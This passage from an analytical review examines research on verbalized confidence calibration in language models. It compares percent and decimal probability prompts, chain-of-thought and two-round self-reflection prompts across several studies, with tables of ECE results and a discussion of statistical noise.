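The team chose these numbers to cover most of the scale, so that the examples would not draw the model toward one part of it. None is a multiple of 0.05. The last answer is plainly wrong, since the Moon has almost no atmosphere and therefore no weather, and the example gives it a probability of 0.08. This shows a model that normally writes something between 0.8 and 1.0 that a very low number is an acceptable reply.

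### Small models and large ones

Models of every size were overconfident. On harder question sets, accuracy fell but stated confidence stayed high, so ECE rose. Models with at least 70 billion parameters had an average ECE of around 0.1 across prompts and question sets. They were better calibrated than smaller models mainly because they were more accurate, although in some families the largest models also stated somewhat lower confidence.

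The best prompt depended on the model's size. Tiny models improved most when the prompt asked for a probability and added nothing else. Giving them examples, asking them to rank several guesses or combining several techniques made their confidence scores significantly less reliable. Examples and ranked guesses helped large models more than simple changes of wording did, and the combined prompt worked best, with an average ECE of about 0.07.

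The right comparison is between the combined prompt and the basic one on the same models, where the paper reports a clear improvement in the calibration diagrams, which plot accuracy against stated confidence. The 30% difference between this 0.07 and the 0.1 for models with at least 70 billion parameters doesn't measure the combined prompt's effect, because the 0.1 is an average over all the prompts, including the combined one, and the group behind the 0.07 also contains a model with 32 billion parameters.

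The probabilities in the five examples average 0.49, far below what these models usually write, so the examples might lower ECE simply by pulling down all the probabilities in the replies. That would make an overconfident model look better calibrated even if it were no better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

The current version of the paper adds two analyses that help to test this. One uses a smoothed form of ECE, which replaces the bins with a continuous curve, so the result no longer depends on where the bin edges fall. The other is a set of diagrams showing how often a model gave each level of confidence to right and wrong answers. With the combined prompt, GPT-4o's right and wrong answers separated clearly, which a uniform shift could not have caused.

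The other analysis splits the Brier score into its three parts. Resolution, the part that rewards a model for telling its better answers from its worse ones, was low for most models because their confidence scores clustered in a narrow range. The combined prompt raised it only marginally. The prompt probably helped models tell these answers apart, as the GPT-4o diagram suggests, but the overall gain across models was small. Most of the fall in ECE could still have come from models giving generally lower scores.

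Models also sometimes copied a number from the examples, so the team removed every reply whose confidence matched one of them. Gemma 2B lost a large share of its replies this way, which matters less because the team had already excluded it from the comparison of prompts. For the other models, the filter may also have removed some replies of 0.89 or 0.77 that weren't copied. The reported ECE excludes the copied numbers, but anyone who uses the prompt will get them.

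### The two 2023 prompts on the same models

When Yang and colleagues ran Tian's single-guess prompt and Xiong's basic prompt on their own models and questions, Tian's gave better-calibrated confidence, particularly for large models.

Both prompts were tested on the same models and questions, so differences in models or questions can't explain this gap. But Tian's prompt differs from Xiong's in range, wording, layout and the words "best guess", and the result doesn't show which of these differences helped.

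The team wrote three variations on Tian's prompt that help to separate these differences. All three keep the range from 0.0 to 1.0.

| Version | Name for the answer | What the number means | Label before the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian's prompt | best guess | the probability that the guess is correct | Probability |
| "Answer" version | answer | the probability that the answer is correct | Probability |
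| Mixed version | best guess | a confidence score "indicating the probability" that the guess is correct | Confidence |
| Confidence version | best guess | a confidence score "quantifying how confident you are" that the answer is correct | Confidence |

(A summary table in the paper credits the words "best guess" to the "answer" version instead of to Tian's prompt. The full text of the prompts shows that it is the other way round.)

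Comparing Tian's prompt with the "answer" version tests whether it matters that the model is asked for a guess. Comparing the mixed version with the confidence version is the study's cleanest test of wording. Both ask for a "confidence score", label it "Confidence", and set the range from 0.0 to 1.0. They differ in how they define the score and in a minor change from "the following question" to "the given task".

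The mixed version is also the closest match to Xiong's prompt, which also describes confidence as a likelihood. The two still differ mainly in the range, the words "best guess" and the layout of the reply. If the mixed version did as well as Tian's own prompt, the label "probability" would explain little of the gap between the 2023 prompts. If it did as badly as Xiong's, the range would be unlikely to explain the gap. The paper plots the results of these variations but draws no conclusion from them in its text, which reports only that Tian's complete prompt beat Xiong's.

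### Was it the decimal or the word "probability"?

Yang and colleagues attribute the best result for tiny models to the "probscore formulation", which asks for the probability that an answer is correct. To measure its effect, they compared the basic prompt with the probability prompt. These prompts also differ in the range of the number and the label before it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a probability.

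The decimal prompt divides this change into two steps, the range first and then the wording and the label:

$$\underbrace{E_{\text{probability}} - E_{\text{basic}}}_{\text{whole change}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{decimal}} - E_{\text{basic}})}_{\text{range}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{probability}} - E_{\text{decimal}})}_{\text{wording and label}}$$

where *E* is the ECE with each prompt. Suppose the basic prompt has an ECE of 0.20 and the probability prompt has an ECE of 0.15. If the decimal prompt also has an ECE of 0.20, the range made no difference and the wording did all the work. If the decimal prompt has an ECE of 0.15, the range did all the work. The comparison that the team used to judge the wording would look the same in both cases.

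Even the first step changes more than the number format. The basic prompt asks for a score "in percentage" without giving its limits, whereas the decimal prompt names both ends of the scale. The "0.0" in the instructions might make a model more likely to give very low scores. A basic prompt that asked for a score "between 0% and 100%" would have ruled out this explanation.

The study also has no prompt that asks for a probability in percent. With it, the four prompts would have formed a complete set:

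| | Confidence wording | Probability wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Percent** | basic prompt | none |
| **Decimal** | decimal prompt | probability prompt |

Without the missing prompt, nobody can tell whether the probability wording would help as much with percentages. It might help only with decimals, for instance if the two together lead a model to draw on statistical writing, where people use such numbers carefully. In that case neither the range nor the wording would have much effect alone, but the two-step calculation would attribute the whole improvement to the wording because it was added second.

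The two prompts with the longer description also differ in both range and wording, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. One asks for a confidence score in percent and the other for a probability from 0.0 to 1.0. The percent version also ends its description with the instruction that "the score should correspond to the empirical accuracy of your answer", which is close to a definition of calibration. The probability version omits this instruction. If the instruction improves calibration, the comparison understates the benefit of switching to probabilities.

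Both of these prompts, and the combined one, also ask whether the answer is correct "or plausible". An answer can be plausible but wrong, so a model that took the request literally would give a high probability for a reasonable mistake, and the scoring would count this as overconfidence. That might partly cancel the benefit of the longer description, especially on common-sense questions, where the wrong options often sound reasonable.

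The paper's comparisons thus differ a good deal in what they can say about the advice to use decimals:

| Comparison | What changes | Finding in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and decimal | range | none |
| Basic and probability | range, wording, label | probability wording best for tiny models |
| Longer description, percent and probability | range, wording, label, one sentence | none for this pair alone |
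| Tian's prompt and its mixed and confidence versions | wording, label | none |
| Tian's prompt and Xiong's prompt | range, wording, label, "best guess", layout | Tian's prompt better, especially for large models |
| Basic and combined | all of these, plus description and examples | combined prompt best for large models |

The text reports an advantage only where range and wording change together. This supports asking for "the probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that your answer is correct", at least for small models of that period, but it does not show that the decimal range causes the advantage. Comparing the basic and decimal prompts could have shown this, but that is one of the comparisons for which the text gives no conclusion.

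Yang and colleagues credit the formulation and never claim that decimals alone improve calibration. There is also some evidence against that idea. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), a paper about models that evaluate other text, reports that a range from 0 to 100 worked better than one from 0 to 1 when the wording stayed the same and only the range changed.

### How far the results carry over

Even in the comparisons where asking for a probability worked better, it is unclear how much the same prompt would help today. The models in the study are more than two years old. The best prompt differed between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and models with 32 billion or more, so it could easily differ again for much stronger models. Yang and colleagues also note that their results may not apply to other model families.

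Newer models may be less sensitive to small changes in wording. *Look It Up* (2025), a study of how models use web search, tested this on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet with 100 questions. It compared a prompt to rate confidence in the answer between 0 and 1 with a prompt to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search.

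This is weaker evidence of stable calibration than it may seem, because correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores their level. If one prompt made a model write 0.7 and 0.5 where the other made it write 0.9 and 0.7, the correlation would be 1, but the average confidence would differ by 0.2. Both prompts also asked about confidence between 0 and 1, so the test doesn't cover the word "probability" or the choice between decimals and percentages.

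The study is also limited by its questions, which all have a fixed correct answer and mostly come with a short list of options. Yang and colleagues chose such questions because they are easy to grade, and they note that their sets vary in subject but not much in form. The study offers no evidence about how well any of the 17 prompts work when a model writes several paragraphs and one number has to cover many separate claims.

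A prompt may also have changed the answers, since each one asks for the answer and the confidence in a single message. One way to check is to compare the uncertainty term from the split of the Brier score. When every answer is either right or wrong, this term depends only on accuracy, so a prompt that changed accuracy would usually change the term too. The term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at an accuracy of 0.7, and 0.16 at an accuracy of 0.8. If two prompts differ in ECE but have the same uncertainty term, they probably differ in the confidence they produce.

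Small differences between prompts may also be due to chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a different answer from the same model, or the same answer with a different confidence. Resampling the questions using replies a model has already written shows how much a result depends on the choice of questions, but not how much the replies would vary, so the resulting error range will be too narrow. With only three models in the tiny group, one that happens to respond well to a particular prompt can have a large effect on the average.

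Finally, only one of the 17 prompts asked the model to reason before answering. It was a version of Xiong and colleagues' prompt that told the model to analyze the question step by step and give its confidence as a percentage. None of the prompts combined written reasoning with a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, although people often want a model to reason before it answers a hard question.

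## Percent against probability in chain-of-thought prompts

In 2025, Zeng and colleagues had eight models reason before answering and asked for their confidence both as a percentage and as a number from 0.0 to 1.0. They tried the second format because Yang and colleagues had reported that asking for probabilities in this range could improve calibration. On average, the choice of format made almost no difference. Expected calibration error (ECE) was lower with the 0.0 to 1.0 format in 26 of 48 comparisons, higher in 21 and the same in one.

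The team mainly wanted to know whether models trained to reason at length state their confidence more accurately than ordinary instruct models. They therefore report much more about the models than about the two formats, which limits what can be concluded from comparing the formats.

### Models, questions and prompts

The eight models belong to three groups that differ in training:

| Training | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | DeepSeek's large models |
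|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Imitation of reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | none |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepCoder-14B | Skywork-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |

The two "distill" models learned from 800,000 examples written by an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, including 600,000 long chains of reasoning. DeepCoder and Skywork start from these distilled models and add reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, using coding problems for DeepCoder and math problems for Skywork. The columns for 14 and 32 billion parameters therefore compare closely related models. The comparison in the last column is less direct, because DeepSeek-R1 is not simply DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning added.

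The models answered six sets of questions:

| Question set | Content | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | competition math | 60 |
| GPQA-diamond | graduate-level science, multiple choice | 198 |
| SuperGPQA | questions from many graduate subjects, at three levels of difficulty | 1,500 |
| LiveBench reasoning | logic puzzles | 150 |
| SimpleQA | little-known facts | 4,326 |
| FreshQA | facts that can change, and questions with false premises | 600 |

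The figure for FreshQA's size comes from *FreshLLMs* (2023), the paper that introduced it. Zeng and colleagues ran the two smallest sets, AIME and LiveBench, five times each.

Several of these sets are much harder than those in the study of seventeen prompts, where average accuracy never fell far below 50%. SimpleQA is the hardest. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The six Qwen-based models in the table got 5% to 7% of its questions right, and DeepSeek-R1 got 30%.

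The percent prompt is also adapted from Wei and colleagues, who asked for a "best guess" and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues added an instruction to reason step by step and a sample reply with a confidence of 80%. For the probability prompt, they changed "confidence score (0% to 100%)" to "confidence probability score (0.0 to 1.0)" and the sample confidence to 0.8.

The rest of the prompt stayed the same. Both versions ask for a best guess, tell the model to reason first, and call the number "confidence". Outside math, they ask for step-by-step reasoning only "if helpful". Neither explains what the number should measure. The third prompt, two-round self-reflection, doesn't help compare the formats.

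The team calculated ECE with ten bins. On SimpleQA and FreshQA, it counted only the questions that a model attempted, leaving out replies such as "I don't know".

### Forty-eight comparisons

Each cell below gives the ECE with the percent prompt first and then with the probability prompt.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | SuperGPQA | LiveBench | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.760 → 0.768 | 0.469 → 0.508 | 0.514 → 0.531 | 0.540 → 0.481 | 0.625 → 0.664 | 0.436 → 0.432 |
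| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.342 → 0.305 | 0.244 → 0.235 | 0.386 → 0.421 | 0.265 → 0.228 | 0.719 → 0.709 | 0.523 → 0.530 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 0.222 → 0.260 | 0.225 → 0.220 | 0.378 → 0.400 | 0.222 → 0.225 | 0.705 → 0.696 | 0.514 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.752 → 0.740 | 0.411 → 0.385 | 0.446 → 0.422 | 0.472 → 0.496 | 0.623 → 0.614 | 0.438 → 0.396 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 → 0.223 | 0.217 → 0.257 | 0.352 → 0.374 | 0.152 → 0.213 | 0.702 → 0.700 | 0.483 → 0.492 |
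| Skywork-32B | 0.183 → 0.195 | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.298 → 0.292 | 0.074 → 0.037 | 0.624 → 0.617 | 0.442 → 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 → 0.562 | 0.354 → 0.368 | 0.427 → 0.414 | 0.389 → 0.308 | 0.515 → 0.505 | 0.356 → 0.376 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 → 0.142 | 0.082 → 0.074 | 0.160 → 0.162 | 0.081 → 0.071 | 0.324 → 0.305 | 0.301 → 0.294 |

The paper reports these figures without totals, so the 26 decreases, 21 increases and one tie come from counting the cells. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the 47 changes would occur more than half the time.

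The average change is −0.001. Results do differ somewhat between the two formats, typically by about 0.020 in either direction, but the differences nearly cancel out. The largest improvement is DeepSeek-V3's on LiveBench, from 0.389 to 0.308. Without it, the average change would be slightly above zero. The largest deterioration is also on LiveBench, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B went from 0.152 to 0.213.

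Neither format is clearly better for any training group. The average change is −0.007 for the instruct models, +0.005 for the distilled models and 0.000 for the models with reinforcement learning. Individual models range from −0.015 for Qwen2.5-32B to +0.019 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model of the same size and family.

If the eight models' average changes are treated as separate measurements, the 95% range for the true average change is about −0.011 to +0.009. An average improvement of much more than 0.01 from the probability prompt is therefore unlikely for models and questions like these. The range should be somewhat wider, because six of the eight models come from the Qwen2.5 family and may react to prompts similarly.

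The pattern is most consistent on SimpleQA, where seven of the eight models had a lower ECE with the probability prompt. The largest improvement was only 0.019 (DeepSeek-R1), while the exception, Qwen2.5-14B, got worse by 0.039. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so one among six question sets is not very surprising. Even if the improvement is real, it has little practical value. The ECE of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, fell from 0.719 to 0.709, so its stated confidence was still about 70 percentage points too high.

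### What 198 questions can show

Most of the changes in the table are between 0.01 and 0.04. Whether they are meaningful depends on how large a change chance alone would produce, for example on GPQA, which has 198 questions.

Even if a model is equally good with both prompts, its answers will vary by chance. If it is overconfident and its stated confidence stays the same, each percentage point of accuracy gained by chance lowers its ECE by 0.01.

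Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of models and found a simple rule for the size of such luck. When two models with accuracy close to *p* each answer the same *N* questions once, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is usually about

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The same rule can describe one model that answers every question twice. If *u* is its chance of getting a question right, the difference between its two scores on that question has a variance of 2*u*(1 − *u*). Wang found that *u* roughly follows a U-shaped distribution, in which a model gets many questions right either almost always or almost never. For that distribution, the average of 2*u*(1 − *u*) is exactly *p*(1 − *p*).

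At an accuracy of 50%, this average is 0.25, so one attempt is right and the other wrong on about 50 of the 198 GPQA questions. Each of these 50 is equally likely to favor either prompt, so one prompt will typically come out ahead by about √50 ≈ 7 questions, or 0.035 in accuracy. The difference will be between −0.07 and +0.07 in 95% of cases.

All eight GPQA changes, from −0.026 to +0.040, are well inside this range. A change of 0.01 corresponds to two questions and a change of 0.04 to eight. None of the changes is evidence that the format matters for that model, but the test could easily miss a real effect of 0.04. About 600 questions would be needed to narrow the 95% range to ±0.04, and about 9,600 to narrow it to ±0.01.

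The calculation is approximate. Wang's data measure accuracy, not calibration, and stated confidence also varies from one reply to the next. When a model does little better than guessing on a multiple-choice set, chance differences can be larger than the rule predicts, and Qwen2.5-14B got only 36% of the GPQA questions right.

Chance also had a large effect on ECE in a different kind of test. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias, recalculated ECE on repeated random subsets of 771 test sentences. The standard deviation was 0.018 for subsets of 150 sentences and 0.015 for subsets of 250. These figures are for a single ECE, and they exclude randomness in the model's replies because the replies were not regenerated for each subset. The average ECE also fell from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500, because small samples tend to make calibration look worse than it is.

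This matters most for the best-calibrated models. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) points out that a measured ECE will probably be above zero on any finite set of questions. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 198 questions, its ECE would be about 0.07 by chance alone if its confidence were spread evenly over ten bins, or about 0.03 if it used only the top three. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.082 and 0.074 on GPQA, so a good part of both numbers may be noise.

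Running a question set several times reduces the noise, but less than adding new questions would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the luck of a single answer from the luck of which questions are in the test. For a comparison of two prompts, with *K* runs of each, this gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)}.$$

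The first term measures how much the effect of the prompt varies between questions, and the second measures the randomness of the answers. More runs shrink only the second term.

If the prompt affects all questions alike, the first term is zero, and the 95% range for a model with 50% accuracy is about ±0.06 on AIME and ±0.04 on LiveBench. No change on AIME falls outside this range. On LiveBench, the changes for three models are clearly outside it: DeepSeek-V3 (−0.081), Qwen2.5-14B (−0.059) and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (+0.061). The prompt probably affected these three models, though ECE fell for the first two and rose for the third.

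Even this wouldn't prove that the format changed how the models judged their answers. Zeng and colleagues report accuracy only for the percent prompt, with which DeepSeek-V3 solved 50% of the LiveBench puzzles. If it solved 58% with the probability prompt and was equally confident, its ECE would fall by 0.08, almost exactly the observed change. The paper also gives no AUROC for the probability prompt, so readers can't tell whether decimals helped a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

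### Training mattered far more than the format

On AIME, Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.752 with the percent prompt, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 0.240. This gap of 0.512 is about 25 times the typical difference between the two formats. Switching Qwen2.5-32B to the probability prompt lowered its ECE on AIME by only 0.012.

The training groups also ranked in the same order with both prompts. On all four sets that require reasoning, and at both 14 and 32 billion parameters, the instruct model had the highest ECE and the model with reinforcement learning had the lowest. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* similarly reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings.

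Much of the difference in ECE, however, comes from accuracy, as the average confidence implied by the AIME results shows.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.097 | 0.752 | 0.85 | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.657 | 0.240 | 0.90 | 0.813 |
| Skywork-32B | 0.513 | 0.183 | 0.70 | 0.928 |

The distilled model was, if anything, slightly more confident than the instruct model. Its ECE was much lower because it solved far more of the problems. Its AUROC was also higher, meaning it was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

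Reinforcement learning seems to have had a different effect on Skywork. The model solved fewer problems than the distilled model it started from, but its ECE was lower because its average confidence had fallen by about 20 percentage points. This is the paper's clearest case of a model becoming better calibrated by stating lower confidence. DeepCoder, the smaller model with reinforcement learning, became better calibrated on AIME mostly because its accuracy was higher. Its ECE was 0.222, compared with 0.342 for the distilled model it started from, while its implied confidence was almost the same (0.80 and 0.81).

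On factual questions, training models to imitate reasoning made their calibration worse. ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.625 to 0.719 at 14 billion parameters and from 0.623 to 0.702 at 32 billion. The distilled models also left far fewer questions unanswered. On SimpleQA and FreshQA together, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 unanswered, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B left 76.

This makes the ECE figures hard to compare, because a model can improve its score by skipping the questions it would get wrong. Zeng and colleagues therefore also compared the models on the questions that all models of the same size had attempted:

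| Size | Instruct | Distilled | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 0.598 | 0.692 | 0.684 |
| 32 billion | 0.591 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek's large models | 0.496 | no model | 0.317 |

The distilled models still had the higher ECE, so skipping hard questions doesn't fully explain the instruct models' advantage. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy on these shared questions was almost the same in all three groups (about 17%), so the distilled model's higher ECE reflects higher confidence. On questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the distilled models were right 2% to 4% of the time, with an ECE of about 0.72.

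DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on both sets of facts, but reinforcement learning does not reliably improve calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models as systematically overconfident when their training rewards only correct answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.178 on one group of factual questions and 0.542 on another before any calibration training.

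### How this fits with the study of seventeen prompts

Zeng and colleagues found almost no average benefit from a format that Yang and colleagues had seemed to recommend. The two results are compatible, mainly because the studies changed different words in their prompts.

In Yang and colleagues' earlier study, the prompt that worked best for small models asked for the probability that the answer is correct. Zeng and colleagues' hybrid wording, "confidence probability score", doesn't specify what the number means. If the earlier improvement came from telling the model exactly what the number meant, the hybrid wording would lose most of that improvement. Zeng and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the earlier study, which never claimed that decimals alone improve calibration.

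The models also differed in size. The small models in the earlier study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the smallest model here has 14 billion. The earlier study's larger models did best with the long combined prompt and its five worked examples, whereas Zeng and colleagues' probability prompt has only one sample reply.

That sample reply may have made the two formats look more alike, because it shows the same confidence in both, as 80% or 0.8. A model that stays close to the sample value will give much the same confidence in either format. On GPQA, accuracy with the percent prompt ranged from 36% to 69%, but the implied average confidence of all eight models was between 0.77 and 0.84. The closeness to 0.8 may be a coincidence, since implied confidence on LiveBench was higher, between 0.85 and 0.97. Testing each prompt without the sample value, or with several different values, would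 help settle this.

Both of Zeng and colleagues' prompts include the words "best guess", whereas only the decimal prompt did in the comparison of the two 2023 prompts. If these words make a model more cautious, they would lower confidence equally in both formats in Zeng and colleagues' comparison.

Finally, the models in the earlier study had to give a number almost immediately after the answer, except with one prompt, while the models here could write up to 32,000 tokens first. If a model has already flagged an error or a doubtful step in its reasoning, its stated confidence can depend on that and not only on the wording of the request, so the format may matter less. Testing this explanation would require comparing both formats with and without reasoning on the same models, which neither study did.

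## Asking for confidence in a second round

Zeng and colleagues also tested two-round self-reflection, in which the model answers first and rates its confidence afterward. Adding the second round moved expected calibration error (ECE) up or down by an average of 0.064 compared with the plain prompt, about three times as much as switching to decimals. Instruct models usually became better calibrated, while reasoning models got worse more often than they got better.

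### The second message

The first message is close to the plain chain-of-thought prompt, but without the request for confidence. The second tells the model to "reflect on the following problem and solution", read both carefully, reason through the solution step by step "if helpful", and give "a final confidence score to the solution". It then gives a sample reply, with a placeholder for the reasoning and a confidence of 80%, and ends with the problem and the solution.

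The message doesn't specify a range, but its sample reply uses a percentage, so the plain prompt is the fair comparison. Zeng and colleagues did not test a second round with decimals, so we can't tell from their data whether the two changes would work better together.

The model answered every question again in this experiment, so its answers could differ from the earlier ones. The first message was slightly different and no longer asked for a "best guess". The paper gives no accuracy figures for the new answers, and it doesn't specify whether the "solution" in the second message includes all of the model's reasoning or only its final reply.

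We have good reason to expect a second round to help, because judging a finished answer is a different task from finding one. For example, someone can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, without knowing how to solve the equation. A model reviewing its work can also read the whole argument at once, whereas a model that gives its answer and confidence in the same response may still be following the reasoning that led to the answer.

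But the model has the same knowledge in both rounds. If that knowledge includes an error, the model will probably give high confidence to an answer based on the error. It may also give an answer higher confidence because it generated the answer itself.

### Instruct models gained and reasoning models did not

Each cell gives the ECE with the plain prompt first and then with self-reflection.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | SuperGPQA | LiveBench | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
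|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.760 → 0.422 | 0.469 → 0.479 | 0.514 → 0.474 | 0.540 → 0.443 | 0.625 → 0.515 | 0.436 → 0.287 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.752 → 0.289 | 0.411 → 0.382 | 0.446 → 0.382 | 0.472 → 0.473 | 0.623 → 0.506 | 0.438 → 0.389 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 → 0.502 | 0.354 → 0.379 | 0.427 → 0.413 | 0.389 → 0.309 | 0.515 → 0.500 | 0.356 → 0.338 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.342 → 0.223 | 0.244 → 0.244 | 0.386 → 0.420 | 0.265 → 0.199 | 0.719 → 0.738 | 0.523 → 0.477 |
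| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 → 0.193 | 0.217 → 0.189 | 0.352 → 0.370 | 0.152 → 0.100 | 0.702 → 0.725 | 0.483 → 0.439 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 0.222 → 0.244 | 0.225 → 0.255 | 0.378 → 0.425 | 0.222 → 0.227 | 0.705 → 0.734 | 0.514 → 0.465 |
| Skywork-32B | 0.183 → 0.076 | 0.174 → 0.208 | 0.298 → 0.338 | 0.074 → 0.080 | 0.624 → 0.656 | 0.442 → 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 → 0.167 | 0.082 → 0.119 | 0.160 → 0.265 | 0.081 → 0.077 | 0.324 → 0.551 | 0.301 → 0.324 |

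Self-reflection lowered ECE in 26 of the 48 cells, raised it in 21 and left one unchanged. That is the same split as for the decimal prompt, but here it hides a clear difference between kinds of model:

| Training | Lower | Higher | Same | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 15 | 3 | 0 | −0.090 |
| Imitation of reasoning | 7 | 4 | 1 | −0.026 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 14 | 0 | +0.024 |

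For the five reasoning models together, the average change is +0.004.

The instruct models' average depends heavily on a few large improvements. It shrinks to −0.050 without AIME, the competition math set. The two Qwen models improved by about 0.12 each, but DeepSeek-V3 by only 0.028, so the benefit may be smaller for stronger instruct models.

The largest improvement is Qwen2.5-32B's on AIME, from 0.752 to 0.289. With the plain prompt, the model solved about 10% of these problems. If it solved as many this time and was still overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 85% to 39%, which is still almost four times its accuracy.

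The largest deterioration is DeepSeek-R1's on SimpleQA, from 0.324 to 0.551. By the same reasoning, its average confidence rose from about 62% to 85%, although it got only 30% of the questions right. One possible cause is what the second message included as the "solution", which isn't specified. R1 writes out its doubts in a long chain of thought, then gives a final reply that leaves them out. If the second message contained only that reply, R1 was judging its answer without the doubts that had kept its confidence down.

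### Why SimpleQA and FreshQA differ

Self-reflection lowered ECE for seven of the eight models on FreshQA but raised it for five of the eight on SimpleQA. Both sets test factual knowledge, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because FreshQA includes false-premise questions or because one set is harder than the other.

The idea about false premises is plausible. A model asked when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize might name a year, but rereading the question gives it another chance to notice that he won only one. Rereading doesn't help in the same way with a question about an obscure date, because it doesn't add to what the model remembers. Separate results for FreshQA's questions with and without false premises would test this, but the paper doesn't report them.

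Difficulty explains less. Qwen2.5-32B did almost as badly on AIME as on SimpleQA, and AIME is where self-reflection helped it most.

The effect also depends on the models' training. On SimpleQA, ECE fell for all three instruct models and rose for all five reasoning models, and the same split appears on SuperGPQA. If training made no difference, the three decreases would fall on exactly the three instruct models only once in 56 times. These are also the two largest question sets, so chance affects their ECE less. On SimpleQA, chance variation in the number of right answers would usually change ECE by no more than about 0.014, and all five increases are larger.

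Reasoning models may gain less from a second round because they already check their work in the first, while instruct models get their first real chance to do so in the second. That would explain why calibration didn't improve, but not why it got worse.

The instruct models' gains on the two factual sets are also less certain than they look, because ECE on these sets excludes the questions a model skipped. Without the request for a "best guess", instruct models may have skipped more of the questions they would have got wrong. That would lower ECE even if the models were no better at judging their answers.

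### Earlier versions of a second look

Well before this, in 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues proposed a second-round method called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. The model never states a number, so there is no scale to choose, but the method requires access to token probabilities.

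Tian and colleagues tested a variant on GPT-3.5, along with prompts that ask for a probability in a second message. These prompts use the same 0.0 to 1.0 range as their one-round prompt, so the comparison changes the procedure but not the scale. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Procedure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
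| Two rounds | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Two rounds, with reasoning before the answer | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| "Is it true?" | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |

One round was best on all three datasets. The second round raised confidence, but it also lowered another score that Tian and colleagues measured: the accuracy of the answers if a user keeps only the most confident ones, averaged over every possible cutoff. This score fell from 0.879 to 0.855 on TriviaQA, from 0.744 to 0.677 on SciQ and from 0.545 to 0.483 on TruthfulQA. Either the model became worse at ranking its answers by confidence, or the answers themselves were worse.

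The poor result for "Is it true?" is partly due to how the team had to run it. They again had to sample, asking the question repeatedly and using the share of "True" replies as the probability. If every reply is "True", the confidence is 1. Temperature scaling, the correction they applied afterward, turns a confidence *p* into

$$\frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta + (1-p)^\beta},$$

and this is still 1 when *p* = 1, whatever value of *β* they fit. Many such cases would explain why the correction barely helped, lowering ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.164 to 0.159. With direct access to the probability, 0.99 and 0.7 would have been distinguishable.

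The second message in the basic two-round prompt asked for the probability and forbade any explanation, so the model could not reflect first. Tian and colleagues also tried letting GPT-3.5 reason in the second round before giving the number, and found no noticeable improvement.

Xiong and colleagues had more success with a method they call self-probing. They start a separate chat, show the model the question with a "possible answer", and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. The model explains its reasoning briefly and then gives its confidence. They based the method on the observation that people often find it easier to spot mistakes in someone else's work than in their own.

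Self-probing gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4 of the strategies compared, but asking for several guesses worked better on GPT-3.5. Even with the best strategies, the models remained poor at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so most of the benefit was in ECE.

### Reviewing the reasoning as well as the answer

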